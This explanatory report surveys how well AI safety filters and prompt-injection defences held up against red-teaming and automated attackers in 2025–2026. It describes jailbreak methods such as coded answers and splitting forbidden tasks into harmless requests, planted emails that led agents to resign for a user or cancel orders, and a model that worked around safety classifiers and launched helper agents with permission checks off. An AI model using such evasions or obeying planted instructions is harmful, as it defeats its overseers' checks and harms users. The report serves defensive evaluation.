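A few newer defences have done well against adaptive attacks, though mostly in tests run by their own developers. He et al. trained models to check, before each action, whether it serves the user's task. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time, with averages of 2.9% and 3.8% on two small models. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that removes suspicious passages from a document and keeps the rest. An attacker who knew its full design succeeded in 4.8% of cases on one question-answering test and 23.2%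 on another, but both results come from a single kind of attack. The earlier defences also looked strong until other researchers tried to break them.

Attackers with access to a model's internals remain very hard to stop. *Heads of Security* (2026) tested a newly trained defence against an attacker with a fixed amount of computing power. The attacker eventually succeeded in 90% of scenarios, compared with 95% against the undefended model.

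The best result for a filter comes from the narrow task of keeping secrets in a model's instructions from leaking. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements of defences with more than 20,000 attacks, using an automated attacker that tried to extract the secrets over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. An output filter written in ordinary application code let no secret through in 15,000 attacks.

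By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.02%, but this bound applies only to attacks like those tested. The filter's task was also easier than detecting malicious intent, because the developer can list in advance the secrets that must not appear in the output, and no such list exists for harmful advice or deceptive emails.

Rules about actions can be similarly precise. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which checks each tool call against fixed rules. Static attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack written to get around the rules succeeded 2.6% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues call this a single small result because they used a weak model and one handwritten attack template. They did not try the kind of automated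 search that broke the filters.

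## How well do the strongest filters block harmful answers?

Most of the filters that failed against adaptive attackers were small, free to download, and designed to recognise planted instructions. AI companies have invested far more in stopping users who ask for dangerous help, especially with weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic has published the most detail about filters for this purpose, so much of the evidence comes from the company that built them.

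### Rules turned into training data

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. They reason that a non-expert who wants to build a weapon needs reliable, detailed answers at many steps, so one lucky answer would help little.

Engineers start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, blocked topics include purifying restricted chemicals, and allowed topics include explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without refusal training writes questions and answers for each category. Software then translates and rephrases these examples and adds known jailbreaks, while another model invents new attacks. Engineers train the classifiers on this material and a large pool of harmless text. To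 cover a new danger, they rewrite the list and generate new examples.

One classifier checks the user's message. A second estimates, after every token of the answer, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the software stops the answer once that probability passes a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer while the model is still writing it. In testing, an error in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which at first looked like a universal jailbreak.

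The team then paid people to attack a prototype, a practice known as red-teaming. About 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, though nine reached that level of detail on more than six. When the graders required full detail, no report succeeded on more than five.

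However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for use in a product. Sharma and colleagues built a practical version by training smaller classifiers on an expanded list of allowed content. In an automated test on chemical weapons, these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation required rose by 23.7%. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and the paid attackers never tried to break this version.

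Sharma and colleagues also estimate how much partial protection helps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a ten-step process, the chance of getting one at every step is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The real protection is likely to be weaker, because a method that works on one step will probably work on similar ones.

### Checking the question and the answer together

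*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses of the first design. Attackers could get a forbidden question past the input classifier by scattering it through a longer harmless text. They could also get a harmful answer past a classifier that read only the answer by having the model write in coded language. Such disguises make the model less useful. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a difficult science test, but it scored 32.3% under one of these attacks and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks suggests that other disguises might lower the score less.

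The new design replaces the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question that led to it. A coded answer is easier to recognise beside the request that set up the code. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, so the team added a lightweight first stage that screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive second stage. The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one leads to another check rather than a refusal.

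In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. A language model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The protected model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. On a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with only four billion parameters needs about eight billion.

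Training the probe is harder than running it, because each training label covers a whole exchange while the probe must give a score at every token. Suppose a harmful answer and a harmless one share the same opening. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score throughout that opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the scores over 16 tokens and weight each token's training error by its averaged score z:

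weight of token t = exp(zₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ / τ)

This is the softmax formula again, with τ in place of the temperature. At τ = 1, a token with a score of −4 gets about 1/400 of the weight of a token with a score of 2. The harmless opening therefore hardly affects training, but a confident false alarm greatly increases the probe's loss.

The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the software combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's, weighted 55% to 45%. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, this pairing let through fewer attacks than a pair of separate classifiers. The probe's and classifier's scores were less correlated than those of two classifiers, and layers protect better when their errors are less correlated.

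The table compares how four versions performed in paid red-teaming, where attackers had to get answers to eight forbidden questions. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if, on more than five of the questions, it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
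|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last system clearly adds less compute than the first. It adds less than 1%, compared with roughly 23.7% for the first system if that system's overhead was close to what Sharma and colleagues measured. It is less certain that the last system is more resistant, because there were so few successful attacks to compare. If it were no more resistant than the first, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about 15% of the time. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system and found its one high-risk jailbreak after 30 hours.

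Some attackers are also stronger than paid volunteers. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe. In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), the method got nearly all of a small set of harmful biology questions past Anthropic's deployed classifier, with little loss in answer quality.

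### Handing risky requests to an older model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with the same two-stage design, extended to cybersecurity. It gave Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, only to vetted partners. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request in Anthropic's apps, the user gets a response from the older Claude Opus 4.8, which is less skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws.

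The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs on a public test of attack skills, after an average of 27 turns. Nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in that test, but Anthropic also arranged two contests with Gray Swan in which people tried to. The private contest, on Fable 5, received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. In the public contest, people attacked Opus 4.8 behind nearly the same safeguards. They made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, though two attacks each worked on a single simple task.

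Contestants couldn't automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, but Anthropic's automated attacker could do both. It completed 5% of its tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. Another testing firm, Trajectory Labs, found a strategy for using Opus 4.8 with Fable-style safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The firm had developed the strategy on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it. The firm also spent about five days on Boundary Point Jailbreaking and got some individual answers, but no universal jailbreak.

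### Two disputed jailbreaks

Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on subjects including explosives and cybersecurity. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic added that getting a model past its own refusals does not turn off the separate classifiers. This is a fair description of the design, but only Anthropic could check which model had written each answer.

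In a second case, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government applied export controls to the model on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone until 1 July because it could not reliably check users' nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

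Both disputes were about how much a jailbreak has to achieve before it matters. Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a four-axis severity scale for cyber jailbreaks.

| Axis | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools |
| Breadth | How many different attack tasks the same technique works on |
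| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique |

The four scores add up to a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at level 0. For example, a jailbreak that reveals the Log4Shell software flaw scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw, but it would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone had published it.

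The scale helps a company decide what to fix first. It does not measure how often a filter fails, since a jailbreak that works every time can still score zero. Anthropic's later statement that it had found no "critical severity" jailbreak is therefore much weaker than a statement that it had found none at all.

### Tasks split into harmless parts

Outside firms also tested the cyber safeguards of Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing it and sent more than 6,500 requests. The firm found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could weaponize. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked 100 harmful questions and 100 that could serve either attack or defence, and got useful information on two of the second group. It also got Fable 5.1 to identify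 known flaws in code, which the rules permit, but not to produce a working exploit.

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. One was the repair of a flaw, which the rules allow. In the other ten, the testers divided a forbidden task into requests that looked defensive or educational, such as a repair and a test for it, or a small general-purpose program. They never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim. Six of the ten led to no working attack. In the other four, a less capable model supplied the critical parts of the attack.

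A filter that judges one exchange at a time has little to go on when a harmful task is split into harmless parts. Reading the question and answer together does not help if both are harmless. Changing the threshold does not solve the problem either, because a threshold strict enough to block the parts would also block programmers who ask for the same things every day.

Tracking the whole conversation helps somewhat. In a test of Mythos 5, a simulated user asked for the components of a covert influence campaign one at a time, and the model refused the later requests because of what the earlier ones added up to. Reviewers found Mythos 5.1 less consistent at this in long conversations. An attacker can avoid this tracking by starting a new conversation for each part, as the testers sometimes did, or by using another company's model. Anthropic also analyses patterns of use, which may reveal a series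 of related requests, but only after the model has answered them.

How much the attackers gained is uncertain. Anthropic expects that less capable models would produce comparable results without Fable 5.1's help, but it does not report testing this. The work took a lot of manual effort, and each approach suited only one task. Splitting therefore looks slow and dependent on skill for now, though better automated attackers could reduce the effort.

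### Subjects the filters do not cover

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from hate speech to malware. An open model without refusal training wrote the attacks. An attack counted as successful only if at least two of three models, each from a different company, judged the answer harmful.

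| Attack | Success rate, Opus 4.8 | Success rate, Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Search through many rewritten requests | 11.5% | 6.1% |
| Repeated rewriting after each refusal | 8.0% | 4.3% (partial test) |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play | 0.18% | 0.04% |

As with prompt injection, adaptive attacks did far better than fixed ones, which almost never worked in nearly 47,000 attempts on each model. Most of the successful adaptive attacks worked within the first one or two rounds of rewriting.

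The results for separate subjects are more informative about filters than the averages are. On cybersecurity requests, the search succeeded 11.4% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.4% against Fable 5 (three successes in more than 700 requests). On child safety, where Fable 5's new classifiers do not apply, it succeeded 13.7% of the time, and on hate speech, insults and discrimination, 10.2%. Differences in training between the two models may explain part of the improvement on cybersecurity, but this pattern would be expected if the classifiers provide most of the protection on the subjects they cover and the model's training provides all of it elsewhere.

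Franco concludes that even the best models remain "reliably breakable" under sustained automated pressure. That is a fair reading for some kinds of harm, and the attacks were cheap. But the 6.1% is a poor estimate of how often an attacker could get help with a weapon, because the requests also include bad medical advice and copyright infringement, and Fable 5 was weakest on insults and misinformation.

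Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in 16 subjects, without the extra classifiers. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the requests on its own and to 99.53% with the system prompt from Anthropic's chatbot. A company that builds on the bare model does not get that system prompt and would have to write a similar one. Fable 5.1 did worse than the previous release, mostly on questions about illegal drugs, where it often refused the request but then gave practical details meant to reduce harm.

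### How much effort a universal jailbreak takes

The AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to break a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of harmful request. UKTN (2025) reported that the time to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, but that every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way.

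The difference between subjects can be almost as large. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a member of the institute says that breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. The speaker attributes progress on safeguards to companies' effort and investment, not to more capable models. A model can therefore get much better at science or programming without becoming harder to jailbreak.

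More recent jailbreaks still took hours to days. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute's team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. In June, the team broke Fable 5's safeguards for single questions about cyberattacks within a few hours. After about two more days, its jailbreak sometimes let an agent carry out several steps of an attack, but the agent could not reliably complete a long attack. The institute warns that these results were interim and that the times cannot be compared with those for other models. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand "several days" of continuous attack by top experts.

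The few days of expert work needed to break a filter will deter a curious amateur, but a state or a well-funded criminal group can easily fund them. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, other people can use it until the company notices and retrains the classifier, so the time needed to break a filter has to be compared with the time needed to repair it. Anthropic took about two weeks to respond to the Amazon report with a new classifier, and has since begun setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

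Protection also varies between companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (August 2026) describes a search for universal jailbreaks across several subjects, partly at random and partly with expert guidance. The search found none on Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and many on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In biology, the expert-guided search found ten on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 on the other four subjects. A stronger search might still find one on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

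### The cost in blocked work

Cunningham and colleagues' final classifier flagged 0.05% of real traffic during a month when the team recorded its verdicts. At a million requests a day, that would be 500 refusals a day, some of them justified. This is negligible for most users, but the refusals fall mainly on people whose work resembles the forbidden subjects. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals for chemistry questions, and the 2026 probe on its own flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did.

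Filters hinder security professionals more. They write exploits and break into systems with the owner's permission, and a request from one of them can be identical to a criminal's. Anthropic says the only difference is who is doing the work and with what authorisation. Fable 5's classifiers can't verify either, so they are meant to block such requests from everyone.

Anthropic also has the classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only low-risk material. It calls this policy a "safety margin". It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and the classifier it added after the Amazon report flagged even more ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5.1 blocks less defensive work than Fable 5 did and lets anyone search source code for flaws. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs,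 which attackers more often have to work from. Its safeguards are also more likely to be triggered than those of Opus 5.

Handing flagged requests to an older model makes these errors less serious, because a programmer whose harmless request triggers the classifier still gets an answer from Opus 4.8. Anthropic can therefore set a stricter threshold than if every false positive ended in a refusal. For work that needs the newer model's full abilities, it offers vetted organisations versions with looser safeguards, relying on a check of who is asking instead of a guess about each request.

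## How much do filters protect agents that read untrusted content?

Anthropic built its misuse classifiers to judge what a user asks for and what the model answers. An agent also needs protection when its user makes a harmless request but someone else has planted instructions in an email the agent reads. The system card for Fable 5.1 describes two filters for this purpose. One checks the content that the agent's tools return, and the other checks the actions the agent is about to take.

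When an agent opens an email, a web page or a file, prompt injection probes check the text before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. A separate classifier checks the agent's tool calls and blocks those that could be dangerous. If a stranger's email asks an agent to forward password resets, the probes should flag the request, and if they miss it, the classifier should stop the message from going out. Anthropic combines both filters in a setting called auto mode, which is now the default in its programming agent, Claude Code. The company's office agent, Claude Cowork, always runs the probes and adds the classifier when auto mode is on.

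Anthropic says that an attack would have to defeat both layers "independently". An attack does have to get past both, but their errors may be correlated, and even a weak correlation makes joint failures much more common. The correlation may be low because the filters check different things. For example, an injection that reads like ordinary office mail may still lead to a payment that looks odd. If the payment also looks like part of the task, both filters may let it through. The card's tests can't show how correlated the errors are. They use the probes alone for coding and computer use, and both filters together in a browser, so the classifier's own contribution is unknown.

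### Coding agents against a trained attacker

The coding tests use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human attackers. Gray Swan trained it on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer models in the same scenarios, making 200 attempts at each scenario. The firm has since built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Each cell in the table gives the result without the probes, then with them. All the models had thinking turned on.

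| Model | Older attacker: successful attempts | Older attacker: scenarios broken (of 40) | Stronger attacker: successful attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios broken (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% → 2.42% | 31 → 20 | 86.87% → 34.09% | 40 → 39 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% → 0.39% | 27 → 11 | 90.93% → 18.21% | 40 → 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% → 0.09% | 7 → 5 | 19.47% → 15.76% | 36 → 35 |

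On Fable 5.1, the probes greatly reduce an attacker's chance of succeeding on a single try, but they barely help against an attacker who gets 200 tries. They cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 56.87% of attempts to 12.80%, but that attacker still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes. In those 36 scenarios, about one attempt in seven succeeded on average.

The probes cut the older attacker's success rate by about the same proportion, but they protected 13 of the 31 scenarios it had broken. The variety of the stronger attacker's training probably explains the difference. An attacker needs only one success per scenario, so one with many different approaches can still succeed even if the probes block most of its attempts.

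The benefit also varies between models. The probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate by about 80% on Opus 5 but only 19% on Sonnet 5. With thinking turned off, they cut it by just 7% on Sonnet 5, from 40.30% to 37.51%. Sonnet 5 resists many of these attacks without help, and the probes apparently miss most of the ones that succeed. A filter adds little if the attacks it catches are ones the model would have ignored anyway.

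Gray Swan trained Shade against models, and the card mentions no training against the probes. The test of the probes may therefore be closer to a static one, and an attacker who had practised on them might get more attacks through.

A result can also go out of date when the attacker improves. In February, according to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 running without safeguards resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. By September, the stronger Shade had broken all 40 coding scenarios on the newer Opus 5, even with the probes on. The setups may differ in other ways, but a better attacker is a more likely explanation than a less resistant model.

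### Why 2% of attempts broke fewer than half the scenarios

With the probes on, 2.05% of the older attacker's attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the formula for repeated attempts would give each scenario a 98.4% chance of falling within 200 attempts:

1 − (1 − 0.0205)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.984

About 39 of the 40 scenarios should then have fallen, but only 18 did. The other models show smaller or similar gaps.

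| Model, with probes | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken if all were equally hard | Scenarios actually broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 2.05% | 39.4 | 18 |
| Fable 5 | 2.42% | 39.7 | 20 |
| Opus 5 | 0.39% | 21.7 | 11 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.09% | 6.6 | 5 |

The successes must have clustered in a minority of weak scenarios. On Fable 5.1, 2.05% of 8,000 attempts is about 164 successes, or an average of about nine in each of the 18 scenarios where any attack succeeded. The attacker's success rate in those scenarios was therefore about 4.6%, more than twice the published average. In each of the other 22 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed.

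A more persistent attacker would probably succeed in some of those 22 scenarios. By the rule of three, 200 failed attempts in any one scenario are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.5%. But all 22 scenarios together had 4,400 failed attempts, so their average success rate is probably below 0.07%.

A low average can therefore mislead a developer whose agent does one of the weak tasks. Anthropic's figures don't identify those tasks. Knowing them would help more than the average, because the developer could remove a tool or require approval there.

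### Screens and browsers

Anthropic used Shade again to test computer use, where the agent works through a graphical screen. Gray Swan trained the attacker directly on 14 scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. The browser test described below used different attacks, with ten attempts per scenario. The table shows successful attempts without filters and then with them, both with thinking on.

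| Model | Computer use: no probes → probes | Browser: no safeguards → auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2.64% → 0% |
| Fable 5 | 2.50% → 1.93% | 6.04% → 0.09% |
| Opus 5 | 0.18% → 0.18% | 2.09% → 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.25% → 1.46% | 0.28% → 0% |

In computer use, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded on Fable 5.1, each in a different scenario, and the probes made no difference. Five succeeded on Opus 5, all in the same scenario, which again shows that a model's weaknesses can be concentrated in one place. These counts are too small to rank the two models.

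Thinking helped Opus 5 far more than the probes did. Without the probes, its rate was 3.57% with thinking off, about 20 times the rate with thinking on. Earlier system cards obscured such differences because Gray Swan had mislabelled some runs with thinking as runs without it.

Models have become much better at this kind of task. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a graphical system succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, they had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in two of 14 scenarios (14%), with or without the probes. If the two tests are roughly comparable, better models account for more of the progress than better filters do.

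Coding was much easier to attack than computer use in the Shade tests, but on Gray Swan's public benchmark, most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 involved computer use and hardly any involved coding. The tests use different scenarios and attacks, so neither shows that one kind of agent is generally safer.

For the browser test, Anthropic prepared 110 environments that it kept out of the models' training and selected so that the model would always encounter the attack. Professional red-teamers supplied the attacks, which Anthropic tested first on the older Claude Opus 4.7 and then on the newer models. The attacks appeared in screenshots or page text, and a program checked whether the injection had worked.

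Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, in ten of the environments, but none succeeded with auto mode on. Across all four models, auto mode reduced successes from about 120 to one, which was on Fable 5. This is the best result for the filters in the card, and much better than the result for probes alone in coding.

By the rule of three, zero failures in 110 environments is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.7% in similar ones. A bigger limitation is that nobody adapted the attacks to auto mode, so this was a static test. The Decoder points out that Opus 5's perfect score in July, on a larger set of browser scenarios, also depended on auto mode.

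Anthropic's earlier browser tests used an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. The attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 was 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The old safeguards therefore stopped only about one in 20 of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while the improved ones stopped more than four in five. In similar tests on Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the success rates with the improved safeguards were 1.9% and 2.4%. Auto mode may well do better than those safeguards, but a test against an adaptive attacker would be stronger evidence.

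### How one filter weakened another

When Fable 5.1's misuse classifiers flag a possible cyberattack, Opus 4.8 takes over the request. If the agent is reading untrusted text, this can put an older model with less resistance to injection in charge of the task just as the agent encounters the attack.

In the coding test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that were sent to Fable 5.1 and received a valid response. The attacker succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself, which implies a success rate of roughly 89% on Opus 4.8.

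The handover also explains why, in the table of coding tests, the cheaper Sonnet 5 surprisingly did better than both Fable models against the older attacker. None of Sonnet 5's requests went to another model. Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests sent to Fable 5, so the test measured very little of Fable 5's own resistance.

The browser test allows a similar comparison for Fable 5.1. The shares of attempts are rounded, so the success rates are approximate.

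| Model that handled the attempt | Share of attempts | Successful attacks | Approximate success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, after a cyber flag | 11% | 20 | 17% |
| Opus 5, after a biology flag | 5% | 1 | 2% |
| Fable 5.1 | 84% | 8 | 0.9% |

Only one attack beat auto mode. It was on Fable 5 and also succeeded after a handover to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks by hand and found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios.

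These comparisons probably exaggerate the difference between the models, because the classifier handed over requests that looked like cyberattacks, and those may have contained the most effective injections. Fable 5.1 might have failed on some of them too. The coding attacker had also trained on earlier Claude models, which may have included Opus 4.8 or closely related models. That could explain why the handover did no harm on Gray Swan's public benchmark, whose attacks came from contests. Attacks on Fable 5 there succeeded 1.13% of the time after a handover and 1.43% without one.

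Even so, a stricter misuse classifier can leave the injection probes with more attacks to catch, because it sends more requests to the older fallback model. Anthropic says it is working on how the two interact. A fallback model more resistant to injection would help. Stopping an agent's task when a classifier flags text from a tool would also help, but more harmless tasks would fail.

Anthropic has kept the arrangement in Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most of its applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Developers who use the model through Anthropic's API have to set up the handover themselves, so they can decide whether to use the handover for an agent that reads outside text.

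Fable 5.2 should trigger the handover less often. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cybersecurity blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Those figures come from Anthropic's own applications, where most requests are presumably harmless, so they don't show how often an attacker's injection would still trigger a handover.

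### Does a real attacker get 200 tries?

Anthropic argues that the Shade tests assume an unusually strong attacker. Shade trains on the exact scenarios of the test and gets 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the victim has set up the agent, and repeatedly sending malicious messages makes them more likely to get caught.

This is a good reason not to read 12.80% as the chance that a planted instruction will work in everyday use. A stranger who emails an office assistant doesn't know what the user will ask, which tools are connected or what else is in the inbox. Failed attempts may also leave evidence, such as flagged messages or refused tool calls.

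But an attacker with a subscription to the same product can set up an inbox or a code project like the victim's, try hundreds of attacks there and send the victim only the best one, so the victim's security team would see one message. Anthropic might notice the trial attacks, since by default it requires customers of its Fable models to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. It would then have to distinguish the attacker from the many researchers and developers who test their own agents.

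An attacker can also send one email to a thousand inboxes instead of making repeated attempts on one person. The large number of attempts in the Shade tests is unrealistic for a stranger targeting one particular person, but quite realistic for an attacker who would settle for any of the thousand.

*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that got Claude Code to run hostile code while auto mode was on. Rehberger puts its success rate at 80%. In a few cases, auto mode blocked the agent's attempt to stop the harmful code. The 80% figure applies to one carefully designed attack, so it is weak evidence about the average attack. But it shows that an outsider without access to Anthropic's test setup can find an attack that usually works against both filters, even though auto mode had a perfect score with Opus 5 in the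 browser test.

A capable agent can also get around its own filters without an attacker. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks. In very rare cases, it started helper agents with permission checks switched off. These events occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. A classifier that inspects tool calls protects the user only if the agent's actions pass through it.

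Another difficulty is that a model may behave differently in a test. Help Net Security reports that remarks about possibly being in a test appeared more often in the output of the two 5.2 models than in that of earlier Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also states that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

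### OpenAI's results

OpenAI's figures show how much harder agents are to protect than chatbots. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports results that OpenAI added to the GPT-5.6 system card in August. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. When planted instructions arrived through a tool, the average success rate was 3.77% on Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% on the other two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna.

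Sol's indirect rate is about 75 times its direct rate. OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the very low direct rate partly reflects training against the same attacker. One of GPT-Red's techniques worked more than 95% of the time on the older GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on Sol. An attacker with different methods might do better.

Sol was the most resistant of the three GPT-5.6 versions on Gray Swan's benchmark, but the least resistant in OpenAI's own indirect tests. Schneier on Security quotes figures that Anthropic published in July, in which attackers succeeded against Sol within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases, only slightly less often than against GPT-5.5 (20.8%). Because the rankings differ, a company choosing between the versions would have to test them on its own tasks.

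GPT-Red also attacked Vendy, an agent that runs a vending machine in an OpenAI office. It got Vendy to lower prices, to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. A content filter would have had trouble catching these actions, because changing prices and cancelling orders are part of the agent's job. Ordinary code could have enforced a minimum price or checked who had placed the order.

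In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* described the difficulty of protecting Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a model to attack the agent. This model could send a draft attack to a simulator, which returned a full record of how the agent would reason and act. The model could then revise the draft and try again before settling on an attack. Outsiders don't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI hoped to find new attacks before they did.

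In one attack the model found, a planted email contained instructions to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. Other attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI responded by training a new version of the agent on the attacks and strengthening the safeguards around it, but published no attack success rates from before or after the update.

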